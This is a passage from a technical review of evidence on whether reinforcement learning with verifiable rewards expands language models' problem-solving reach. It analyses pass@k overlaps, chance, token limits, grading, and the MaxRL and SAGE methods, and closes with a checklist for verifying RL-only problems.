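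| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88.0 | 9.8 | −2.2 |

OLMo-2-1B is the exception, since nearly a tenth of the problems it solves after RLVR are new, about five times the share for any other model. It still loses more problems than it gains. Its row isn't directly comparable with the others because Wu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and with only 256 responses per problem. With fewer responses, more problems are solved in one test and missed in another by chance, which adds to both the gains and the losses.

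Every row shows a net loss, but some of the losses are small. If each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 gains to 104 losses would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 to 23 about one time in three. The splits for the two ProRL models, Skywork and AceReason-7B are much too uneven to be explained by chance.

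Every starting model in the table had already been trained further after pretraining. Five of the RL models started from versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus started from a model already fine-tuned for reasoning, and OLMo started from a version trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The counts are therefore evidence about what RLVR adds after such training, not after pretraining alone.

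The choice of tests affects the counts too. The totals leave out Reasoning Gym, where ProRL keeps its lead on a few tasks even at the largest budgets. They include SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where ProRL-1.5B-v1 loses 26 questions and gains 3. About a sixth of that model's losses are therefore in factual recall rather than reasoning.

### How much room was left for discovery

A problem is RL-only if the RL model solves it and the base model doesn't. The base model here, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, solves 597 of the 600 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23 and MATH500 within 8,192 attempts. At most three problems on those four tests could therefore be RL-only, regardless of what RLVR taught the model.

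We can allow for this by dividing the gains by the number of problems the base model missed. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gains 48 of the 841 problems its base model missed, or 5.7%, and loses 175 of the 2,563 it solved, or 6.8%. AceReason-7B gains 4.4% and loses 2.0%. By this measure, discovery looks much less rare than a rate of 1 or 2% suggests.

Raw counts are a better guide than percentages to whether AceReason-7B's coverage grew. If we sampled the same model twice, it would gain and lose about the same number of problems, but the gains would be a larger percentage because there are fewer unsolved problems than solved ones. The percentages therefore don't show that AceReason-7B gained more than it lost, only that a low discovery rate is partly a property of the test and that harder tests would be more informative.

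Some Reasoning Gym tasks leave more room for improvement over the base model. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solves 28% of problems on the first attempt and the base model solves 4%. ProRL reaches 30% with two attempts and doesn't improve after that, while the base model reaches 40% with 1,024 attempts. RL could have added up to 60% of the problems to those the base model solves, but ProRL solved fewer in total.

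Wu and colleagues also trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and compared each checkpoint with the starting model, using 256 responses per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61 relative to the start. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints solved slightly more problems than the starting model, but the final ones solved fewer. A comparison that uses only the final model can therefore miss problems that RLVR made solvable temporarily.

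### Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems

To see whether any further training would cause such losses, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same collection of problems, DeepMath-103K. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. The other learned with DAPO. With 256 responses per problem, these are the problems each copy gained and lost relative to the original model:

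| Test | Original model solves | Fine-tuning gained / lost | DAPO gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC23 | 40 of 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH500 | 482 of 500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 172 of 272 | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 528 of 675 | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

Over these five tests, the fine-tuned model solves 97 problems that the original model does not and misses 46 that the original solves. The DAPO model solves 45 new problems and misses 110. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned and original models each solve 19 problems, but only 15 are the same, and the DAPO model solves 20. The DAPO model does better than the fine-tuned model on the first attempt on several tests, including MATH500 (85.0% against 78.2%) and Minerva (40.8% against 36.0%). On Minerva, the fine-tuned model overtakes it at about 16 attempts and leads by 12 points at 256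 attempts.

So further training doesn't inevitably cause the losses, and the starting model could learn to solve more problems. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because written solutions contain far more information than a mark of right or wrong and can include methods that the original model would never have sampled. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of samples they tried.

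The same table also shows that a high overlap is weak evidence that training added nothing. Over the five tests, the original model solves 96% of the problems that the DAPO model solves and 92% of those that the fine-tuned model solves. If an overlap above 90% meant that training had added nothing, then the fine-tuned model would have gained nothing from learning thousands of worked solutions. The balance between gains and losses distinguishes the two methods much more clearly than the overlap does.

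### Solved sets overlap because problems differ in difficulty

Nearly every competent model solves the easy problems on a test, and few solve the hardest. So one model can solve almost every problem that another solves, even if neither was trained from the other.

Suppose a test has 60 easy problems that two unrelated models both solve, 20 very hard ones that neither solves, and 20 in between. Within the sampling budget, the stronger model solves each of the middle problems with probability 0.8 and the weaker one with probability 0.2, independently. On average, the weaker model solves 64 problems, and the stronger one solves 63.2 of those. The overlap is 99%, even though the models' results are independent on the middle problems, which are the only ones that can distinguish the models.

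The totals alone guarantee some of the published overlap. Of the 500 problems in MATH500, Yue and colleagues' base model solves 480 and their RL model solves 467. Both models must therefore solve at least 447 of the same problems, which is 96% of what the RL model solves. The observed figure is 99%.

AIME24 leaves more room for the sets to differ. If the two models had solved 23 and 19 problems picked at random, the chance of the larger set containing all of the smaller one would be about 1 in 6,000. That rules out coincidence, but models don't solve problems at random. Some problems are harder than others, which could produce the same nesting even if the RL-trained model inherited nothing from the base model.

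Wu and colleagues' results include a case where the problems one model solves are a subset of those an unrelated model solves. Phi-4-reasoning, the starting point for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, solves all 500 MATH500 problems within 4,096 attempts, including the 381 that OLMo-2-1B solves after RLVR. Microsoft trained Phi-4 and the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo, so nobody would conclude that OLMo's reasoning originated in Phi-4. The example is extreme, because Phi-4-reasoning is much stronger and had sixteen times as many attempts, but the inference from subset to origin would be the same as for a base model and its RL-trained version.

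A proper control would compare the RL model with an unrelated model that solves about as many problems as the base model does at the same sampling budget. If the RL model's solved set overlapped equally with both, difficulty would explain the nesting. If it overlapped clearly more with its own base model's, the excess would be evidence of shared abilities. Excluding problems that almost every model solves would make the test more sensitive. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues always compare an RL model with the model it came from or with one trained from the same start, so their results can't separate shared abilities from difficulty.

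Yang compared 18 RL models with the distilled or otherwise reasoning-trained models they started from, using 300 physics problems, eight responses per problem and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The RL models and their starting models solve similar numbers of problems overall. The RL models solve 83% of what their starting models solve, and the starting models solve 85% of what the RL models solve. Across all 18 pairs, there are 392 cases where only the RL model solves a problem and 457 where only the starting model does. The overlap is nearly symmetric at this small budget, so calling the starting model's solved set a near-subset of the RL model's is as reasonable as the reverse. Chance and unfinished responses account for many of the differences.

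When one model is better than another, we expect it to do better on a single attempt and also to solve more problems in many attempts. ProRL raised average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 65.4%, yet ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained only 5 mathematics problems at the large budgets and lost 56. An ordering of problems from easy to hard can't by itself produce that reversal, so the reversal is much better evidence than the nesting for Yue and colleagues' account, in which RLVR makes existing successes more reliable.

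### Solving the same problem in different ways

A problem counts as shared as long as each model reached a correct final answer at least once. Yue and colleagues print a base-model response to an AIME24 problem about 900 residents who may own a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade or candy hearts. All 900 own candy hearts, 437 own exactly two of the four things, and 234 own exactly three. The problem also gives the number of owners of each of the other three things, and the task is to find how many residents own all four.

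The base model's response counts all four things and subtracts the repetitions:

$$900 = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 - 437 - 2 \times 234 - 3X$$

This gives $X = 73$. Another solver might ignore the candy hearts because everyone has them. Then 437 people own exactly one of the other three things and 234 own exactly two, so $437 + 2 \times 234 + 3X = 195 + 367 + 562$, which also gives 73. If the base model always used the first method and the RL model always used the second, the problem would still count as shared.

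Yang looked for such differences directly. He chose 40 physics problems at random from those where the starting model was right in one to four of its eight responses and the RL model was right more often. A language model that didn't know which model had written which response identified the step that made the RL response right and the other one wrong. A second reader then searched for that step in the starting model's other responses. On 12 of the problems, the two responses differed only in the form of the answer or in the grading. The other 28 yielded 26 decisive steps, and the starting model had written each of them in at least one of its responses. In 17 cases, its wrong responses stated the step but didn't carry it through.

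This tests for shared strategy more directly than any count of solved problems does. The result is less surprising, however, because the test included only problems the starting model had solved at least once, and a correct response will usually contain the step that matters. Two solutions can also share a step and arrange the rest differently, so a shared step doesn't establish a shared strategy. Within those limits, the result suggests that on problems both models can solve, the RL model mostly carries out the same ideas more reliably.

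## Checking problems that only one model solves

A problem can appear to be RL-only, meaning that only the RL model solves it, by chance, because the base model ran out of tokens, because the answer checker rejected its correct response, or because the RL model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Similar errors can hide a real RL-only problem. For instance, if the base model guesses the answer once in 1,000 attempts, the problem counts as solved by both models.

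### Chance

A model that solves a problem with probability $s$ has a chance of $1-(1-s)^n$ of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts. If $s$ is 0.001 for both the RL-trained model and its base model, each has a 23% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. There is then about a 17% chance that only the RL-trained model solves it, and the same chance that only the base model does, although the models are equally good at it. With 1,024 attempts each, this 17% rises to 23%. With 8,192 attempts it falls to 0.03%, but problems with a success rate near 0.0001 will then often be solved by only one model.

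If a model fails $n$ times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of $s$ that solves $(1-s)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The limit is 1.2% after 256 failures but 31% after eight, so a model that has missed a problem eight times may still solve it quite often. The limit assumes that we chose the problem in advance. If the base model solves each of 100 problems slightly more than 1.2% of the time, it will fail all 256 attempts on about five of them, and the limit will be too low for all five.

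The remedy is to draw fresh responses from both models on the problems that only the RL model solved. The RL model needs resampling too, because its one success may have been lucky. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) does something similar by splitting each model's responses into halves. (Chen Yang is not the Shan Yang who wrote *What Outcome RL Buys*.) ProRL started from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solves one of them in 53 of its first 64 attempts and 52 of the next 64, but solves the other in none of the 128. If ProRL still solved the second problem 11% of the time, it would fail all 128 attempts about once in three million trials.

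Researchers can also subtract the number of base-only problems from the number of RL-only ones, which on average cancels the noise between equally good models. But the remaining difference can come from problems that the base model can also solve. If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt and the RL model with probability 0.01, then with 256 attempts each, the problem appears as RL-only 71% of the time and as base-only 2% of the time.

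Subtraction can also hide real gains, because some base-only problems are real losses. Chen Yang found that 2% to 3% of the problems the base model solves drop to zero successes after RLVR, while most problems that were equally hard become easier. On the lost problems, more than 99% of the RL model's responses finish normally with a boxed answer, and they tend to repeat the same wrong answer. The RL model still fails on most of these problems when it continues from up to 4,096 tokens of a correct base-model solution.

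### Chance and the crossing curves

Chance also affects the pass@k curves that started the debate. Estimates at neighboring values of $k$ reuse the same responses, so a separate error bar at each $k$ can't show that two curves cross. Showing a crossover requires a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once, with the RL model ahead at some $k$ and behind at a larger one. Chen Yang applied this test to nine public RL models at token limits between about 3,000 and 16,000. Only one showed a crossover, by a narrow margin, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

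Four of the nine are SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues used as evidence. On Chen Yang's set of 1,000 problems, at least three of these models' curves visibly fall below the base model's, but the single narrow pass came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A failed test doesn't show that there is no crossover. In simulations for ProRL at a limit of 16,000 tokens, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size Chen Yang estimated, even with 256 responses to each of the 1,000 problems.

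For averages over a test, adding problems helps much more than adding responses per problem. DeepScaleR-1.5B is another RL model with the same starting point as ProRL. With about a million responses in total, 4,000 problems with 128 responses from each model would reveal DeepScaleR's loss at 16,000 tokens 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 responses from each model. Deciding whether one particular problem is really RL-only does require more responses to that problem.

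### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that guessed AIME answers uniformly at random from 0 to 999 would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. That is 19 out of 30, as many as Yue and colleagues' RL model solved. Language models don't guess uniformly, and their wrong answers often repeat. But a model whose final answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one by luck, and Wu and colleagues found that some RL models' final answers vary less than their base models' do. Lucky answers could therefore help the base model most when many attempts are allowed, which is when it overtakes the RL model.

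Yue and colleagues recognized this risk and read the reasoning themselves. They took the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and looked for at least one correct response with valid reasoning:

| Test | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Yue and colleagues left out a seventh AIME24 problem that the base model had solved, because the response skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was valid. The check removes slightly more of the RL model's successes than of the base model's, so it is no evidence that luck explains the base model's lead. But with only six hard AIME24 problems per model, it can't rule out a moderate effect of luck. Yue and colleagues also point to programming, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible because a response must pass every test. Their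 LiveCodeBench lists also show more problems solved only by the base model than only by the RL model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. This measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. It then applies the pass@k formula to that smaller count. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 4 of 1,024 responses, but the reasoning is wrong in all four, its pass@1024 on that problem is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

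Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL version, DAPO-32B. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each response several times, and counted the reasoning as correct if any, most, or all of the verdicts were favorable. The base model caught up on pass@k as $k$ grew. On CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized the answers.

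If this is right, some of the AIME problems that pass@k counts as solved by both models are solved only by the RL-trained one. The result doesn't extend to the other tests. RLVR made little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon finds valid solutions, and no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and answers in less regular forms. Wen and colleagues tested only one main pair of models, though they also repeated the training themselves and found the same pattern on AIME in earlier checkpoints.

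Errors by the judge could produce part of the gap. Suppose it accepts 5% of flawed solutions, and on some problem neither model ever reasons correctly. If the base model reaches the right answer 10 times, it has a 40% chance of getting credit for valid reasoning. If the RL model reaches it 200 times, it is almost certain to get credit. Wrong rejections also favor the RL model, because the judge is more likely to reject a single valid solution than to reject all of fifty. Judging each solution several times reduces these errors but can't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time. Wen and colleagues read some of the verdicts on the hardest problems, and they report that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. To settle the matter, people would have to read the accepted and rejected responses on the problems where the two models' results differ, without knowing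 which model wrote each response.

Their definition also requires reasoning to be complete, so a base model that skips steps may lose credit for a solution it could have written out in full. The AIME24 response that Yue and colleagues left out is an example.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to make correct reasoning more probable. Their main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly and 90% of those reach the right answer, against 10% of the rest. The average reward is then 0.26. After GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, responses with correct reasoning score +1.46 on average and the others −0.36. But the proof concerns reasoning that the model already samples during training, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view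 that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent. The proof is also compatible with flawed reasoning persisting. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, accuracy on most of the easier training problems was near 100% after 180 steps, but many of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

Chen Yang instead objects that both sides of this dispute treat the crossing of the pass@k curves as established, although most of the visible crossings don't pass a proper test. Chen Yang's study scores only final answers, so it can't show whether the base model's reasoning is valid.

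### Token limits

A response that reaches the token limit without a final answer counts as wrong. Models distilled on long reasoning run out of tokens often, and RLVR usually teaches them to finish sooner. A tight limit therefore creates RL-only problems that disappear when the base model has room to finish. Chen Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. The leads are the RL model's pass@k minus the base model's, in percentage points:

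| Token limit | Base responses cut off | RL responses cut off | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at largest $k$ | Crossover passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 ($k=64$) | no |
| about 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 ($k=256$) | no |
| about 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 ($k=64$) | yes |

The RL model's lead on a single attempt shrinks by more than half between the lowest and the middle limit. A reader who saw only the results at the lowest limit would also conclude that RLVR had not reduced the model's performance at 64 attempts.

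Half of those problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data. Chen Yang therefore repeated the comparison at the highest limit on 1,060 competition problems outside that data. DeepScaleR and ProRL, both with 1.5 billion parameters, again started ahead but were about two points behind at 128 attempts. Two RL models with 7 billion parameters, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, showed no reliable loss.

A tight token limit can also lower the RL model's score relative to the base model's. On two programming tests with a limit of 8,000 tokens, both 1.5-billion-parameter RL models scored higher than their base model on a single attempt. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off half of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of the RL models' responses, and both RL models scored lower than the base model at every $k$ up to 64.

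More tokens may not help a purely pretrained model that doesn't reliably stop. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails to finish 78% of its responses within 8,000 tokens, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version scores 38 points higher even at 128 attempts. Learning to stop and give an answer may account for much of that lead.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

In a preprint dated 27 October 2026, Shan Yang, an independent researcher, separated these effects for 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang drew eight responses per problem from each RL model and from its starting model, at several token limits up to about 64,000, then split the change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing (giving an answer before the tokens run out), reliability (being right once finished), and reach (solving problems that the other model can't).

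For the first two parts, let $f$ be the share of responses that finish and $a$ the accuracy of those that do. Then pass@1 is $f \times a$, and the change splits exactly:

$$\Delta\,\text{pass@}1 = \underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\,a_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, while the RL model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 54%. The formula assigns 18 points of this gain to finishing and 6 to reliability, but 3 of the 18 could equally be assigned to reliability.

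Shan Yang measures reach by adding up the RL model's accuracy on the problems where the starting model finishes all eight responses and gets every one wrong. Yang then subtracts the starting model's total accuracy on the problems where the RL model finishes every response and gets them all wrong, and divides the result by the number of problems. A problem that only the RL model solves therefore adds much less if the model solves it once in eight attempts than if it solves it every time.

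At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more responses accounts for 82% of the change. The clearest example is an updated version of ProRL. On physics problems, at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, it finishes 99% of its responses, while its starting model finishes 45%. Finishing adds 20 points, while reliability falls by almost 3. Much of this advantage disappears when the starting models have more tokens. On problems where RL models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, their accuracy was 68% and the starting models' was 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Shan Yang used half of the responses to choose these problems and the other half to score them, so the choice doesn't inflate the result.

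For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finishes at least 93% of its physics responses within the RL model's training limit. Reliability rises in all 16, by about 3 points on average. Reach on these physics problems averages only 0.3 points across the 20 models. The highest reach for any model on any of the four test sets is 2.1 points, on 276 competition math problems. This is equivalent to a net gain of about six problems that the RL model always solves.

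The rule that all eight responses must finish excludes some problems where the RL model may have made a real discovery. If the starting model never gets a problem right but leaves at least one response unfinished, the study counts any gain there as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain for the 13 models in this analysis whose starting models seldom ran out of tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 6 of the 72 such problems that the RL models had got right. Counting all such problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise reach by less than one point for each of the 13 models, but it would raise the updated ProRL's reach at 8,000 tokens to 6.7 points.

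### Which RL-only problems survive

Shan Yang then checked individual RL-only physics problems, using only cases where the starting model had finished all eight responses and got them all wrong. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 121 such cases among RL models trained from four starting models:

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Starting model solves it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
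| No longer RL-only when both models write new responses | 22 |
| Answers differ only in form | 9 |
| Starting model's answers are wrong in substance every time | 3 |

Shan Yang read another 23 cases at the models' own training limits, but did not resample them, and found two more. This brings the total to 5 of 144, or 3.5%. Two of the five came from the updated ProRL, which had unusually long training on data that included some science.

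We shouldn't take 3.5% as a general rate. The 300 physics problems in this set are ones that another reasoning model could solve at least sometimes, so the set leaves out many of the problems where new ability would show. Shan Yang also tested 671 physics problems, mostly harder and without this filter, and the 276 competition problems. There, each model wrote 24 more responses to the problems that only it or only its counterpart had solved. The table shows how many the same model solved again while its counterpart still failed:

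| Test | RL-only | base-only |
|---|---|---|
| Harder physics | 162 of 448 | 70 of 289 |
| Competition mathematics | 44 of 159 | 17 of 60 |

About a third of the RL-only cases pass this weaker check, and they outnumber the base-only cases that pass by more than two to one on both sets. The difference per pair of models is about five problems on the physics set and between one and two on the mathematics set. So the RL models have a small net gain at 32 attempts, but it might not last with more attempts, where base models often catch up.

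The strongest cases come from QuestA, whose training prompts included parts of a reference solution, and KnowRL, whose training prompts included hints about the relevant knowledge. On the harder physics set, these two models produced 19 cases in which the RL model answered correctly at least four times in eight and the starting model never did. A language model compared the answers with the reference solutions and upheld 13 of the 19 cases. None of the 19 was due only to a difference in the form of the answer.

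The form of an answer affects grading more for large models. In one recurring case, the checker treats 0.000225 g and 0.225 mg as different answers. A more flexible language-model judge accepted 3% to 6% of the rejected physics answers from the smallest models and 10% to 17% of those from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. After this regrading, the starting model in the 32-billion-parameter pair had solved 29 of the 68 problems it had supposedly missed eight times, and reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4.

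### Whether the winning response contains a new step

A problem that only the RL model solves is more interesting if its solution depends on an idea that the base model never produces. Shan Yang had language models compare 143 pairs of responses, one correct from an RL model and one wrong from its starting model, without being told which was which. In 80 pairs they reported a step that appears only in the RL model's response, and in 71 a step that appears only in the starting model's. Two responses to a hard problem nearly always differ somewhere, so a step missing from one failed attempt is poor evidence of a new idea.

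Shan Yang then checked the claims in 50 randomly chosen pairs by hand, again without seeing which model had written what, and upheld 10 of 26 claimed RL steps and 9 of 19 claimed starting-model steps. A search of four other responses by the starting model found 9 of those 10 RL steps. A later check of cases that the search had missed upheld one more RL step, which changed the result to 9 of 11. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 10 runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Yang also both designed the study and did the checking, and no person confirmed that the steps found in the other responses were the same as the RL steps.

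The result also concerns single steps, and the starting model may write every step of a solution across different responses yet almost never write them all in one, as with the twenty-step task described at the beginning. Shan Yang's result is therefore stronger evidence that the starting model can write the individual steps than that it can produce the complete solution.

Before RLVR, all 20 models already wrote long reasoning, mostly because of distillation. They may have learned the relevant steps from a stronger model's solutions, which would leave little for RLVR to add. The study therefore can't show what RLVR adds to a purely pretrained model. It also used only eight responses per problem, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used.

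Shan Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but the model did no better on other hard problems. Giving the model each problem's physical setup, for example as a hint, changed its behavior in training but did not clearly help it more on new problems than ordinary RLVR did. The runs had at most 60 updates, so they are weak evidence about training that lasts thousands of updates.

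### A checklist for RL-only problems

Before accepting that RLVR made a problem solvable, a researcher should:

1. Draw fresh responses from both models after choosing the problem. The RL model should solve it again, and the report should give the upper limit on the base model's success rate, about $3/n$ after $n$ failures.
2. Put the base-only problems through the same checks and publish both counts.
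3. Raise the token limit until the base model finishes nearly all its responses, and list any problem with unfinished responses separately.
4. Read the base model's rejected answers for correct results in another form or unit.
5. Have people check the reasoning behind both models' correct answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Search the base model's wrong responses for the step that decides the problem. If the step is there, RLVR may have improved how reliably the model uses it.

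## Solutions reported to lie beyond the base model

Results from three training methods, MaxRL, SAGE and ProRL, seem to contradict Yue and colleagues. Each method changes ordinary GRPO to make training more likely to preserve rare solutions, and each paper reports reasoning that the base model lacked or almost never used. The models were tested on ordinary mathematics benchmarks and published puzzles, where chance, lucky answers and unusual wording can all be mistaken for new reasoning.

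### How MaxRL rewards rare successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL. Ordinary RL raises the average over problems of $p$, the probability that the model solves a given problem in one attempt, while MaxRL aims to raise the average of $\log p$. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.002 adds as much to $\log p$ as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, although the second change adds 400 times as much to accuracy.

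The logarithm can be expanded as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts at a problem all fail, or one minus pass@k. Raising $\log p$ therefore raises the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. MaxRL uses about as many terms as the number of responses it samples per problem, so sampling more responses changes the training objective as well as reducing noise.

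In practice MaxRL differs from GRPO by one line of code. After subtracting the group's average reward, MaxRL divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. These are the scores that each correct response gets in a group of 16:

| Correct responses in the group | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | +15.00 |
| 4 | +1.73 | +3.00 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | +0.07 |

When only one response in a group is correct, MaxRL gives it nearly four times as much weight as GRPO does, and it gives less weight to a correct response on an easy problem. But if no response in the group is correct, the model learns nothing from that problem under either method. It can start solving such a problem only through what it learns from other problems.

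### Three problems that only MaxRL solves

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and with MaxRL, for 1,000 steps each, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. For each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, they drew 4,096 responses from the base model and from each trained model. The base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 problems. The MaxRL model solved 27, including all the problems the other two solved and three that neither solved. From this result and a perplexity test, the researchers conclude that MaxRL "can induce capabilities beyond what is present in the base model".

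MaxRL solves four problems that the base model does not and fails none that the base model solves, while every RL model in Wu and colleagues' overall counts loses more problems than it gains. MaxRL's four gains are weak evidence by themselves, because four changes would all be gains one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely. The evidence is stronger across the wider tests, in which the researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of these eight cases.

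MaxRL gave correct answers to the three new problems in 15 of 12,288 attempts in total (0.12%). Random guessing would get about 12 correct. The base model got none in the same number of attempts, so these models clearly don't guess at random, but MaxRL's 15 correct answers could still be luck. To rule that out, someone would have to check the reasoning in those responses.

The distribution of the 15 successes across the three problems also matters. If there are five on each problem, a base model with the same success rate would fail all 4,096 attempts at a given problem less than 1% of the time. If there are 13 on one problem and one on each of the others, it would fail every attempt at a given one of those other two 37% of the time. Sampling new responses from all three models would show how many of the three problems the base model really can't solve in 4,096 attempts.

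Majority voting is less sensitive to luck, because a lucky answer rarely becomes the most common one. On BeyondAIME, another set of competition-style problems, the most common of MaxRL's 4,096 answers is correct for 14% of the problems, compared with 7% for each of the other two models. On AIME 2025, MaxRL gets 26.7% and the other two get 23.3%, a difference of one problem. So MaxRL improves reasoning on hard problems, but majority voting can't show that the base model never reaches the same answers.

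### Perplexity of the 15 correct responses

The researchers also scored the 15 responses with all three models. The responses have very high perplexity under the base model and the GRPO model. For comparison, they scored 15 incorrect responses from the base model, and these have much lower perplexity. They take the difference as further evidence of new capabilities.

The two sets of responses differ in which model wrote them as well as in whether they are correct. Text sampled from a model usually has low perplexity under that model, particularly at the temperature of 0.6 used here, so we would expect some gap even if MaxRL had learned no new strategy. MaxRL's wrong answers to the same three problems, of which there are more than 12,000, would be a better comparison.

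MaxRL's greater randomness also raises the score. During training, it keeps higher entropy than GRPO and writes longer responses. The base model's average log-loss on an RL model's responses equals the RL model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. Suppose two RL models both diverge from the base model by 0.10 nats per token, but one has an entropy of 0.10 nats per token and the other 0.40. The difference in entropy alone raises the perplexity of the responses under the base model from 1.22 to 1.65.

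High randomness can therefore make familiar reasoning look new, which is the reverse of the problem with Yue and colleagues' experiment.

### SAGE and unusual reasoning

*SAGE* describes a method for guiding models towards "underexplored or previously inaccessible reasoning modes". SAGE changes the distribution that the KL penalty pulls the model towards, by multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by a guide factor. In the most successful version, every position where the model's entropy $H$ exceeds 1.2 nats contributes a factor of

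$$1 + 0.3\,(H - 1.2)$$

A position with an entropy of 2.2 nats contributes a factor of 1.3, so ten such positions multiply the weight of a response by about 14. This makes it easier for the model to keep responses that pass through points where its next-token probabilities were spread across many tokens.

The researchers illustrate the effect with an invented example in which the guide factor raises a correct solution's probability from 1 in a million to about 1 in 8,000. They call the solution newly accessible because their threshold is 1 in 10,000. The example uses a guide 100 times stronger than the one in their experiments, although they point out that the effect multiplies over many positions in a long response. They also acknowledge that SAGE only redistributes probability among responses that the starting model could already produce, so "inaccessible" here means too rare to sample.

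The evidence that SAGE produces unusual reasoning includes the perplexity test on two AIME geometry problems, which didn't separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The best SAGE model averages only 6.3% accuracy on AIME. At that rate, about four of a model's 64 responses to each problem would be correct, though these two problems may be easier or harder than average. All the high-perplexity responses could be wrong, in which case they would be evidence that SAGE makes the model try more things, but not that the model finds new ways to solve problems.

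### Why familiar reasoning can have high perplexity

SAGE itself gives a good reason to distrust the perplexity test. It considers surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, as a signal of unexplored reasoning, but finds that surprisal mostly picks out rare phrasing and uncommon numerical expressions, and can be high when the reasoning hasn't changed. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so it has the same weakness.

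Suppose a 1,000-token response uses the base model's most common method but phrases it unusually, so that the base model gives 200 of the tokens a probability of 0.2 each and the rest 0.9. Its perplexity is 1.50. The earlier example, with one decisive step that the base model takes once in a million attempts, had a perplexity of only 1.13. Searching for high-perplexity outliers would therefore turn up the familiar method instead of the new one.

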